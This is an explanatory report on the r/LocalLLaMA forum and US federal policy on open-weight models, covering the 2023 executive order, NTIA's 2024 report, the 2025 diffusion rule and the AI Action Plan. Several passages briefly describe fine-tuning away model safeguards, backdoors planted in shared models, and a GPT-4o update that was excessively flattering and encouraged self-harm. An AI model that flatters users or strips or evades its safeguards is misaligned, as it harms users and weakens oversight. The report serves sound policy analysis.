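# r/LocalLLaMA and US federal policy on open-weight models

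## What r/LocalLLaMA is and what its members say about regulation

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on Reddit for people who run AI language models on their own computers instead of through a company's website. They can do this because some developers put finished models online for anyone to download. In October 2023 an executive order asked the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of that practice. The US federal government has returned to the question several times since, and its answers affect what the forum's members will be able to run.

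Members mainly download weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture and some software, the weights are enough to run it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own or licensed services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of a closed one. Local inference means running a model on hardware one controls. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change its behaviour or skills, and people with modest equipment can often do it.

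### From a leak to a forum

The forum takes its name from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the weights only to researchers, who had to apply and were considered case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the weights, which let users download them directly from one another's computers. Within days Meta asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to take down copies. Hugging Face complied, but Meta could not remove the copies people had already saved.

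The weights alone were not much use on a home computer, because Meta's own code was written for an NVIDIA graphics processor, and a sufficiently powerful one cost $1,599 or more (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*). On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary processor and ordinary memory. To produce each new word or word fragment, a computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Gerganov's program reduced the amount of data to move by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, in fewer bits. Seven billion weights fill about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 at 4 bits. On 11 March the software developer Simon Willison got the 7-billion-weight LLaMA working on a laptop, with the quantized model taking up 4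 gigabytes (Willison, 2023). In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) expected LLaMA to matter less as a model to build on than as proof that home computers could run a large language model.

The forum grew around that discovery and soon covered every model people could run at home. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of the forum's posts, reports that by April 2025 it ranked in the top 1 percent of Reddit's communities by size. Members gave the researchers practical reasons for running models locally. One used a model in therapy work, where patients' words had to stay private. Another had seen a company's unannounced updates break a working setup. A third estimated that processing a large batch of text cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider.

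A rule on publishing weights would affect most members indirectly. Few of them could train a large model from scratch, which one member called "no longer something that can be done in a garage", so a legal duty on Meta or DeepSeek would affect which models they can download. Some members also publish models, and a broad enough rule would bind them directly. When one member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM, others lent computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, then shared the results publicly. Much of this downloading and publishing happens through Hugging Face, which also took on the founding team of llama.cpp in February 2026. Lee, Li and Widder describe the company as close to a point that everyone in local AI must pass through, so a duty placed on it could affect both the model files and the llama.cpp software.

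Many members care more about a model's weights than about the other things its developer might publish. Some insist that nobody should call a model "open source" unless its developer also releases the training data and code. But others said they could never afford to retrain a model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with its weights.

### What the study counted

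This account of members' views rests on published research and reporting, not on the threads themselves. Its main source is a study by Lee and colleagues, who gathered the forum's posts and comments from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025 and removed bots, deleted items and one-word replies. That left 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, far too many to read, so they ran a topic model, software that represents each post's meaning as a list of numbers and groups posts whose numbers are close together. They chose 23 of the resulting 56 topics and, from the posts with the most comments in those topics, took 55 to study what members mean by openness and why they use open models, and 79 more to study how members build things together. The first author then labelled passages of the discussions by theme, and the team met to debate the labels.

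The sample size is unclear. The methods section first reports 134 posts (55 plus 79) and 2,270 comments, then 124 posts and 14,813 comments. Perhaps the researcher coded 2,270 comments out of 14,813 in the threads, but Lee and colleagues do not say so, and this would not explain the ten-post difference.

Regulation was the largest subtheme under the heading "Open Source", with 85 of 314 coded passages (27 percent), followed by convenience with 61 and the proper meaning of "open source" with 58. In the full table of themes for those 55 posts, regulation had fewer passages than building tools (219), openness as a business strategy (94) or sensitive data (89).

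These counts cover what came up in busy threads and cannot be used to estimate the share of members who hold a view. The researchers favoured posts with many comments, and arguments over policy may well be overrepresented among them. The 5,647 people in the sample were 9.2 percent of everyone who commented in the period, and at least half of them left only one comment there. The counts exclude people who only read the forum. Reddit's users also skew young and male, and the researchers could not correct for this because 99 percent of the forum's participants have no label showing who they are.

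The study is also limited as a source on federal policy. The only measure named in its findings on regulation is SB 1047, a bill in the California legislature. The researchers did not sort passages by political event, so their table does not show how the forum reacted to the 2023 executive order. Their data stop in January 2025, before that year's federal AI Action Plan. The study does contain general arguments against regulating open models, which readers can compare with what safety researchers have written about the same facts since 2023.

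### The members' arguments and the replies

Members suspected that "safety" was a front for regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep rivals out. One wrote, "They can't stop open source altogether, but they can heavily stifle it", and expected only large data companies to be left with good training data. Members also objected to what they called the "kill switch" in SB 1047. A developer cannot switch off a copy of a model on somebody else's computer, so requiring this ability is very hard to reconcile with publishing weights.

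Safety researchers accept part of this. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an early and full case for holding some future models back, lists wider control over AI among the benefits of openness. It suggests other ways to secure that benefit, such as staged release to gradually larger groups, or structured access, in which outsiders use a model under the developer's supervision. For a member of r/LocalLLaMA, structured access is a poor substitute because it normally leaves the weights with the developer, and local inference is meant to end dependence on the developer. The paper also includes licensing requirements and fines among the tools governments might need. These would burden a volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model more than they would burden Meta.

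Incumbents' self-interest does not fully explain why people worry about open weights, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. It credits open weights with countering the concentration of AI in a few rich firms, but it also says that release is difficult or impossible to reverse and that users can fine-tune safeguards away. Z.AI would gain nothing from a rule that shut out open weights, so this concern is hard to attribute to incumbents protecting themselves. The framework covers only models near the frontier of capability, so it would probably exempt most models that fit on a home computer.

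Members and safety researchers agree that a company cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Members argued that a company which releases weights is "preemptively making any legislation against AI a lot harder", since "enforcement becomes pointless" once the files are out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) supports their argument by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month.

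The safety literature draws the opposite conclusion from this, which is that if nothing works after release, the decision has to be made before it. Seger and colleagues observed that open release has no "undo" function, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for the same reason. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is the bluntest, stating that a developer must not release a model it cannot release safely.

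The members' argument doesn't address that, because it concerns models that are already public. Choksi and colleagues' finding also weakens it: users move to each new model as it beats the last, so models go out of date quickly. A law that stopped the next release would therefore hurt users before long, even if every old file survived. Lee and colleagues would prefer rules based on how people deploy a model, not just on the scale of its training. Such rules would protect local users, but regulators would have to monitor deployment, which open weights make difficult.

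Another argument was that bad actors exist with or without open models. "Does the absence of an LLM [large language model] prevent people from scamming others?" one member asked. A standard way to test this argument is to estimate marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* as the amount by which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. In those terms, the member was claiming that the marginal risk of scams is close to zero.

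The evidence is against that for some harms. A user can delete an open-weight model's filters, train it on examples until it stops refusing, or edit the weights directly. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, along with variants built for malicious tasks. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That last finding is the strongest because it concerns actual harm and a tool that offenders evidently prefer, though it is about image models and the forum mostly discusses text. The count of altered text models is weaker evidence because it does not separate crime from other uses. One member of r/LocalLLaMA compared a model with heavy safety limits to "a dull knife that can't cut", and members seek out "uncensored" models for writing horror stories and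 for erotic role-play.

Some safeguards are also harder to remove than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards. Casper and colleagues still expect enough fine-tuning on enough data to defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase the amount required. Testing each release for marginal risk can also miss a large total increase in risk from a series of releases that each add a little.

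The forum's members may be more worried than their critics might suppose. Lee and colleagues write that members saw a low risk of misuse, but their table has 14 passages under high perceived risk and 14 under low. The example they give for high risk is about companies that sell artificial companionship, so the two sets of passages may be about different dangers.

Finally, members predicted that if the trusted sites closed to them, people would turn to a black market with less secure channels. One wrote that it is one thing to trust files from Hugging Face or GitHub and "another to trust things from a random torrent". The worry has a technical basis. One sampled post describes the dangers of malicious files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, and Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes between many people, any one of them can plant a hidden behaviour in it.

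The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that motivated people will find copies elsewhere after a takedown, but describes removal from the big sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A takedown could plausibly keep out some careless wrongdoers and also send some honest users to worse sources, though the subreddit's members were guessing at the size of the second effect. If a rule kept a developer from publishing weights in the first place, there would be no copies to share unless somebody leaked or stole the file. LLaMA leaked one week after Meta began offering it to selected researchers, an arrangement that resembles the first step of a staged release.

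## The 2023 executive order and the 2024 NTIA report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two of its sections affected people who publish or download model weights. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government on very large models. Section 4.6 called for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the study on 30 July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

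### What companies had to report

Both sections concerned "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied this term to models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights) and uses in many settings. Such a model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Safeguards added by the developer did not exempt a model.

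A company can't easily tell before training whether its model will meet a definition like that, so the order used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were to apply until Commerce set its own technical conditions.

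A company developing or planning to develop such a model had to tell the government about its training plans, its security measures, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. A separate duty applied to anyone with a very large computing cluster, defined as machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that peak, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. The cluster duty covered individuals as well as companies, but only companies had to report on models.

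Section 4.2 required developers to send information to the government, but it did not ban them from releasing models or require a licence, which the government could have refused. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani noted that the order contained neither licensing nor liability rules, and thought it good news on balance for people who favour openness. They considered liability as dangerous to open models as licensing. A developer cannot control what strangers do with published weights, so heavy enough liability for misuse would amount to a ban on publishing them.

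The order left some doubt about what might come later. It told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The requirement that a company describe how it protected its weights also fits oddly with a plan to give them away. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, said it was unclear whether a developer could publish a model above the threshold at all. Nothing in section 4.2 forbade it, so a company could presumably have reported that it was about to put the weights online. The government would then have had time to look for some other power to stop the release.

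Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. On 11 September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The bureau would keep the answers confidential. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing to add. The rule would be a nuisance for a company of Meta's size but would require nothing of people who run Meta's models at home.

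### How far home users were from the threshold

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

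Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training data is 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³

This is under 1 percent of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is 38 percent. To pass 10²⁶ with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

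Downloading or running a model involves no training, so neither counted towards the threshold. Fine-tuning does count as training, but on a tiny scale. Suppose a member of r/LocalLLaMA fine-tunes all of Llama 2 70B on 10 million tokens, a substantial amount of text for a hobby project. The same formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 24-millionth of the threshold. A graphics card doing 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in roughly twelve hours if the model fit in its memory. The same card would need about 32,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

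It was less clear whether the compute used to train a model also counted toward its fine-tuned copies. Narayanan and colleagues assumed that fine-tuned models would not need registering, and saw this as a limitation of the scheme because cheap fine-tuning can produce a model that behaves very differently. Understanding AI treated the question as open and criticized both answers. Requiring everyone who modified a model to run their own red-team tests would burden small companies and flood the government with paperwork, while exempting them would give malicious users an easy way around the rules. The question would not have mattered in practice to the forum's members until an open-weight model exceeded the limit of 10²⁶ operations. Even with all of Meta's training compute counted, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would have been at 38 percent of that limit.

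### Whether open models would have reached it

When Biden signed the order, every open model fell well below the threshold, according to Narayanan and colleagues. According to Understanding AI, no released model of any kind was known to exceed it, and the rumoured figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 was about 2 × 10²⁵. The companies most likely to exceed the threshold soon, including Meta, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before deploying them, so the main change for them was having to share the results.

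The longer-term worry was that the threshold was fixed while training runs grew. Llama 3.1 405B took about 45 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released a year earlier. A further 2.6-fold increase would have crossed the threshold. Understanding AI had suggested that 10²⁶ might no longer be a high bar "in five or ten years", but the growth between those two models suggests a shorter timeline.

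Developers whose models crossed the executive order's reporting threshold would only have had to file reports. But Narayanan and colleagues expected that if reporting became a burden, some developers would keep their models just under the threshold, creating a lower tier of models shaped by the rule. They also thought the registry might lead to licensing. Either outcome would have affected which models were available to r/LocalLLaMA users.

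The order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Without a vote in Congress, Commerce could have raised the threshold to keep pace with the largest models or lowered it to catch smaller ones, so the long-term effect on open models depended on decisions that officials had yet to make.

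Another, more basic objection was that size is a poor guide to danger. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, although it was too small to meet the order's definition. This is good evidence against a parameter threshold but weaker evidence against a compute threshold, which would have treated the two models as near equals. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7 × 10²³ operations, nearly as many as for Llama 2 70B.

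Better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute, and NTIA expected any numerical measure to go out of date gradually. It saw that this could justify moving a compute threshold in either direction. If the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time, a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous ones, which is a reason to lower it. But if very many people can train powerful models, the government may be unable to enforce a low threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

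### The consultation on open weights

Section 4.6 gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The section cited substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model". Commerce also had to examine which voluntary, regulatory or international measures might manage those risks. NTIA published a request for comment on 21 February 2024, with a 30-day deadline, and received 332 written replies.

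Several organisations argued against restrictions. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports that EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes models, called restrictions costly for comparatively little benefit. EleutherAI also mentioned users in medicine and personal finance who have to keep information private, much like the forum member who used a local model in therapy work. The software company Databricks wanted developers to be free to publish the weights of even the most advanced models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was more cautious. It did not ask for immediate export controls but wanted the government to have them ready in case open models became capable of serious biological harm.

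Respondents also disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In the comments that NTIA quotes, the Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes image and text models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months for GPT-2 to eight or ten months for GPT-3.5. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, considered how rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the gap again.

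A search for published accounts of r/LocalLLaMA members' reactions or comments to NTIA turned up none.

### How NTIA tested for marginal risk

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, the idea that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out earlier in 2024, and commenters generally supported the choice. It made the test stricter than theirs by setting three conditions:

1. Dual-use models with open weights must pose more of the risk than dual-use models with closed weights.
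2. Dual-use models must pose more of it than other technology, such as search engines, and more than AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. Future open-weight models must add to the risk from those already released.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It included the comparison with existing releases because a restriction works best on models that are still unpublished. The comparison is open to Casper and colleagues' objection that small increases in risk build up over many releases. NTIA wrote that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another, but it offered no way to add up the increases.

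NTIA's 2024 report reached clear conclusions about few risks. It said that no current model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought phishing and similar tricks might be the most significant part of that risk in the near term. NTIA accepted that safeguards were easy to remove, citing an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. It could not establish how much real harm resulted from removing safeguards.

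The NTIA report's firmest finding was that open models had increased the marginal risk of synthetic child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without the subject's consent. Open models let people produce such images quickly and in huge numbers, whereas the provider of a closed model can more easily block the requests.

This finding is hard to reconcile with NTIA's own test. One of the finding's main examples, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far fewer than the "tens of billions" in the order's definition. Under the second condition, a harm that smaller models can cause equally well does not count as a marginal risk of dual-use models. NTIA admitted that its discussion of harms to society extrapolated from models too small to qualify. A restriction written around the order's definition would therefore have covered neither the best-documented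 harm in the report nor the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that people commonly run at home.

NTIA's list of benefits included the privacy and control that draw people to r/LocalLLaMA, and the chance for researchers without large budgets to study how models work. NTIA was more doubtful about the effect on competition. It expected open weights to help small companies build products, but not to change competition much among developers of the most advanced models, because training one still costs so much.

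### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA chose to monitor open weights after also considering whether to restrict them or to accept or actively promote them. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have cut off some of the research that might answer the question, and the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, which is disputed. A purely hands-off policy would have made it harder for the government to understand or prepare for the risks. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the approach.

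In practice this favoured openness for the time being, because developers could keep publishing models while the government gathered evidence. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious risk might appear only after somebody had released a model that posed it. Its answer was to watch the leading closed models, assuming that open models would gain the same abilities months or years later. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". If Stability AI was right that the gap had fallen to eight or ten months, the government would have had that long to notice a dangerous ability, agree on a response and put it into effect.

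Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence by encouraging audits of advanced models, including closed ones, and requiring them where appropriate and legal. It would also fund research and keep a list of specific risks, each with warning signs, thresholds and possible responses. To evaluate the evidence, officials would measure how long open models took to match the capabilities of closed ones, and compare the warning signs with the thresholds. NTIA wanted them to look beyond parameters and compute to factors such as a model's training data, number of users and performance on particular tasks. If marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits, the government would consider acting.

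An appendix applies the process to the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build it with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. Under the example grid, the government would do nothing if building the weapon took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier. If somebody with a master's degree could build it with materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and left real thresholds to specialists, so the report does not specify how much evidence would justify a restriction. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so the plan depended on hiring and money that NTIA could not supply.

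The possible actions ranged from better phishing filters and controls on physical materials to a complete ban on distributing a model. One option was to require model-hosting platforms, which for r/LocalLLaMA would have meant Hugging Face, to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA did not recommend this in July 2024, and suggested that the government might subsidise open models in the meantime.

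## The 2025 diffusion rule and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, less than six months after NTIA chose to monitor open weights without restricting them, the Commerce Department placed the first US export control on model weights. It covered only closed models. The control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the diffusion rule. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January, in the last week of the Biden administration, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

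### Chips and countries

Most of the rule was about advanced AI chips. It required a licence to send them to any country but relaxed that requirement for some destinations. A guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), sorts the destinations into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
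|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Generally no licence for companies based there | No licence for companies based there, if they store the weights securely |
| 2 | Every country not in another tier, such as India and Brazil | Licences up to a national quota | Commerce would normally refuse |
| 3 | China, Russia, 20 other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | Commerce would normally refuse | Commerce would normally refuse |

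Each tier 2 country had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 high-end graphics processors for 2025 to 2027, which its government could double by giving the United States certain assurances. The bureau meant the quota to be enough for developers there to train models just short of the most advanced. Some of those developers, such as the Abu Dhabi institute behind the Falcon models, publish their models' weights.

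The rule barely restricted the graphics cards that people use at home. Exporters could send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to almost anyone outside tier 3 without a licence.

### The control on closed weights

The diffusion rule added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same as the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. Developers of such models could now also need permission to send the weights abroad. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the control was aimed at the next generation of models. It also applied to closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology.

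The bureau's security argument was mainly about theft and diversion. An adversary without the thousands of chips needed to train an advanced model could obtain a finished one instead. Having the weights would let it remove the safeguards more easily and keep using the model indefinitely. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single leak could spread them around the world. The bureau considered the risk from even one such case extreme, so it planned to refuse most applications from outside tier 1.

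Foreign customers could still use the most advanced models through a website or an API, since neither gave them the weights. Seger and colleagues had suggested similar structured access as an alternative to open release.

### Why the bureau exempted published weights

The bureau exempted weights that anyone can download, even though most of the security case applies even more strongly to them. This followed its general practice of not requiring licences for published technology. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they were trained with less compute and partly because closed developers kept their better algorithms private.

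It concluded that, "for now", the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. It cited small research groups working on safety, small companies that had built leading translation apps on open models, and governments that wanted to examine models for themselves.

A second exclusion let developers freely export any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. Each better open release would therefore have freed some closed models from the control.

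*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, compares the exemption to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. In January 2025 the comparison was premature, because the exemption let through no known model that the threshold would otherwise have caught. But the rule gave the bureau no way to stop somebody from publishing the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, and the comparison would fit if that happened.

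### When the rule could cover a fine-tuned open model

The exemption also covered models derived from published weights, up to a limit on additional training. The bureau's preamble gives the limit as 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but the binding text sets it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a moving benchmark, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one.

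Call the benchmark N, and let M be the larger of N and 10²⁶. Let T be the derived model's total training compute, including the original developer's share, and A the part added afterwards. The control covered the derived weights only if they remained unpublished and both of these conditions held:

T ≥ M and A > M / 4

Suppose N is below 10²⁶, so that M is 10²⁶, and a company starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Adding slightly more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ would satisfy the second condition but bring the total to only about 6.3 × 10²⁵. To satisfy the first condition as well, the company would have to add about 6.2 × 10²⁵, considerably more than Meta used to train the original model.

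For a larger starting model, the second condition could determine whether the result is exempt. If the published model had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another 1.5 × 10²⁵ would bring the total above 10²⁶, but the result would still be exempt because the addition is less than a quarter of M.

Another provision covered models trained on the output of other models, a common source of data for fine-tuning. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model was closed, the exporter also had to count the operations used to train that model. An ordinary fine-tune of a large model would fall far below 10 percent, since nearly all the operations were in the original training.

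The control could realistically have applied to a company that took a large open model, trained it much further and kept the result private. Publishing a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face would have exempted a member of r/LocalLLaMA, whatever the model's size.

### Whether the control set a precedent

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that any licence requirement for weights sets a precedent. The rule's wording offers some support for this, since the bureau wrote that it was "not today imposing controls on open-weight models" and that the government would keep watching for risks that might call for action. Export rules are also exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. This one took effect two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, so officials could have extended it to open weights with very little warning.

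To extend the controls to published models, though, regulators would have had to break with their general treatment of published technology and probably defend the change in court against a First Amendment challenge. The objection also doesn't answer the case for protecting closed weights from theft. Someone could accept that case and still want Congress to prohibit any extension to published models.

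### Repeal and rescission

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, ending the order's reporting requirements. The diffusion rule remained in place because its legal authority came from a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

In April, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the diffusion rule, arguing that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese technology, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 13 May, two days before exporters were due to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it with a simpler one. The head of the bureau told its staff not to enforce the existing rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

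The rule stayed in the federal code because a press release can't remove a regulation. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the blanket instruction not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and warned exporters that they could be liable, since the government has five years to bring a case.

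Commerce had already tried once to issue a formal replacement. On 26 February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule was meant to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule, according to the government's regulatory agenda. The formal repeal was still pending at the end of June, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

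The repeal appears to have come that November. An interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It restored earlier licence requirements for chips and added others, including one for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the bureau formally repealed the diffusion rule, which is consistent with the interim rule restoring the earlier chip requirements.

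It is less certain that the control on model weights was removed too. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither the diffusion rule nor model weights. The answer matters to developers of large closed models, but it changes nothing for people who download open ones, because 4E091 never covered published weights.

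### The AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking the 2023 order, Trump signed another that called for an AI plan within 180 days. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray counted more than 90 recommendations in the plan in *Winning the Race* (2025). One section is devoted to encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

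The plan's economic argument for open models is that startups can build on them without depending on a closed model's provider. Businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. The geopolitical argument is that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values" (quoted in FedScoop, 2025).

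The AI Action Plan leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer. Its section on open models doesn't mention marginal risk, the test NTIA had used a year earlier. Elsewhere, the plan recommends that Commerce evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

To support open models, the plan recommends making large-scale computing more affordable for startups and academics. Cloud companies often require long contracts, so the White House wanted agencies to help develop a market where people could buy computing time more like a commodity. It also wanted to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. NTIA would bring companies and other interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, a more promotional role than the monitoring it had proposed for itself in 2024.

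These are recommendations to federal agencies. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), describes the plan's policy goals as nonbinding. Trump also signed three executive orders that day, which were binding on agencies. They dealt with political bias in the language models agencies buy, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. None of them required or prohibited publishing weights.

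Soon after the plan's release, in August 2025, the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA announced $152 million for Ai2, a non-profit research institute, to build fully open models for science. This matched the plan's aims, though the money came from the foundation's own budget and from NVIDIA, which sells the chips open models run on. The export measures took much longer, as the rule withdrawn in March 2026 shows. The administration's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* describes this as a possible sign that the administration wants more American open-weight models.

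The plan also recommends that Commerce study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of how often they repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. On 30 September 2025 the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The center found that they trailed American models in performance and security and repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often.

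Running such a model at home keeps a user's data away from DeepSeek's servers, but it does not fix bias or weak security in the model. Users can try to correct those by fine-tuning.

### Leadership, privacy and cost

The federal case for open models partly overlaps with the reasons r/LocalLLaMA members gave Lee and colleagues, such as keeping sensitive data private and not depending on a provider. Members gave those reasons before the plan came out, so they are not evidence of how the forum received it.

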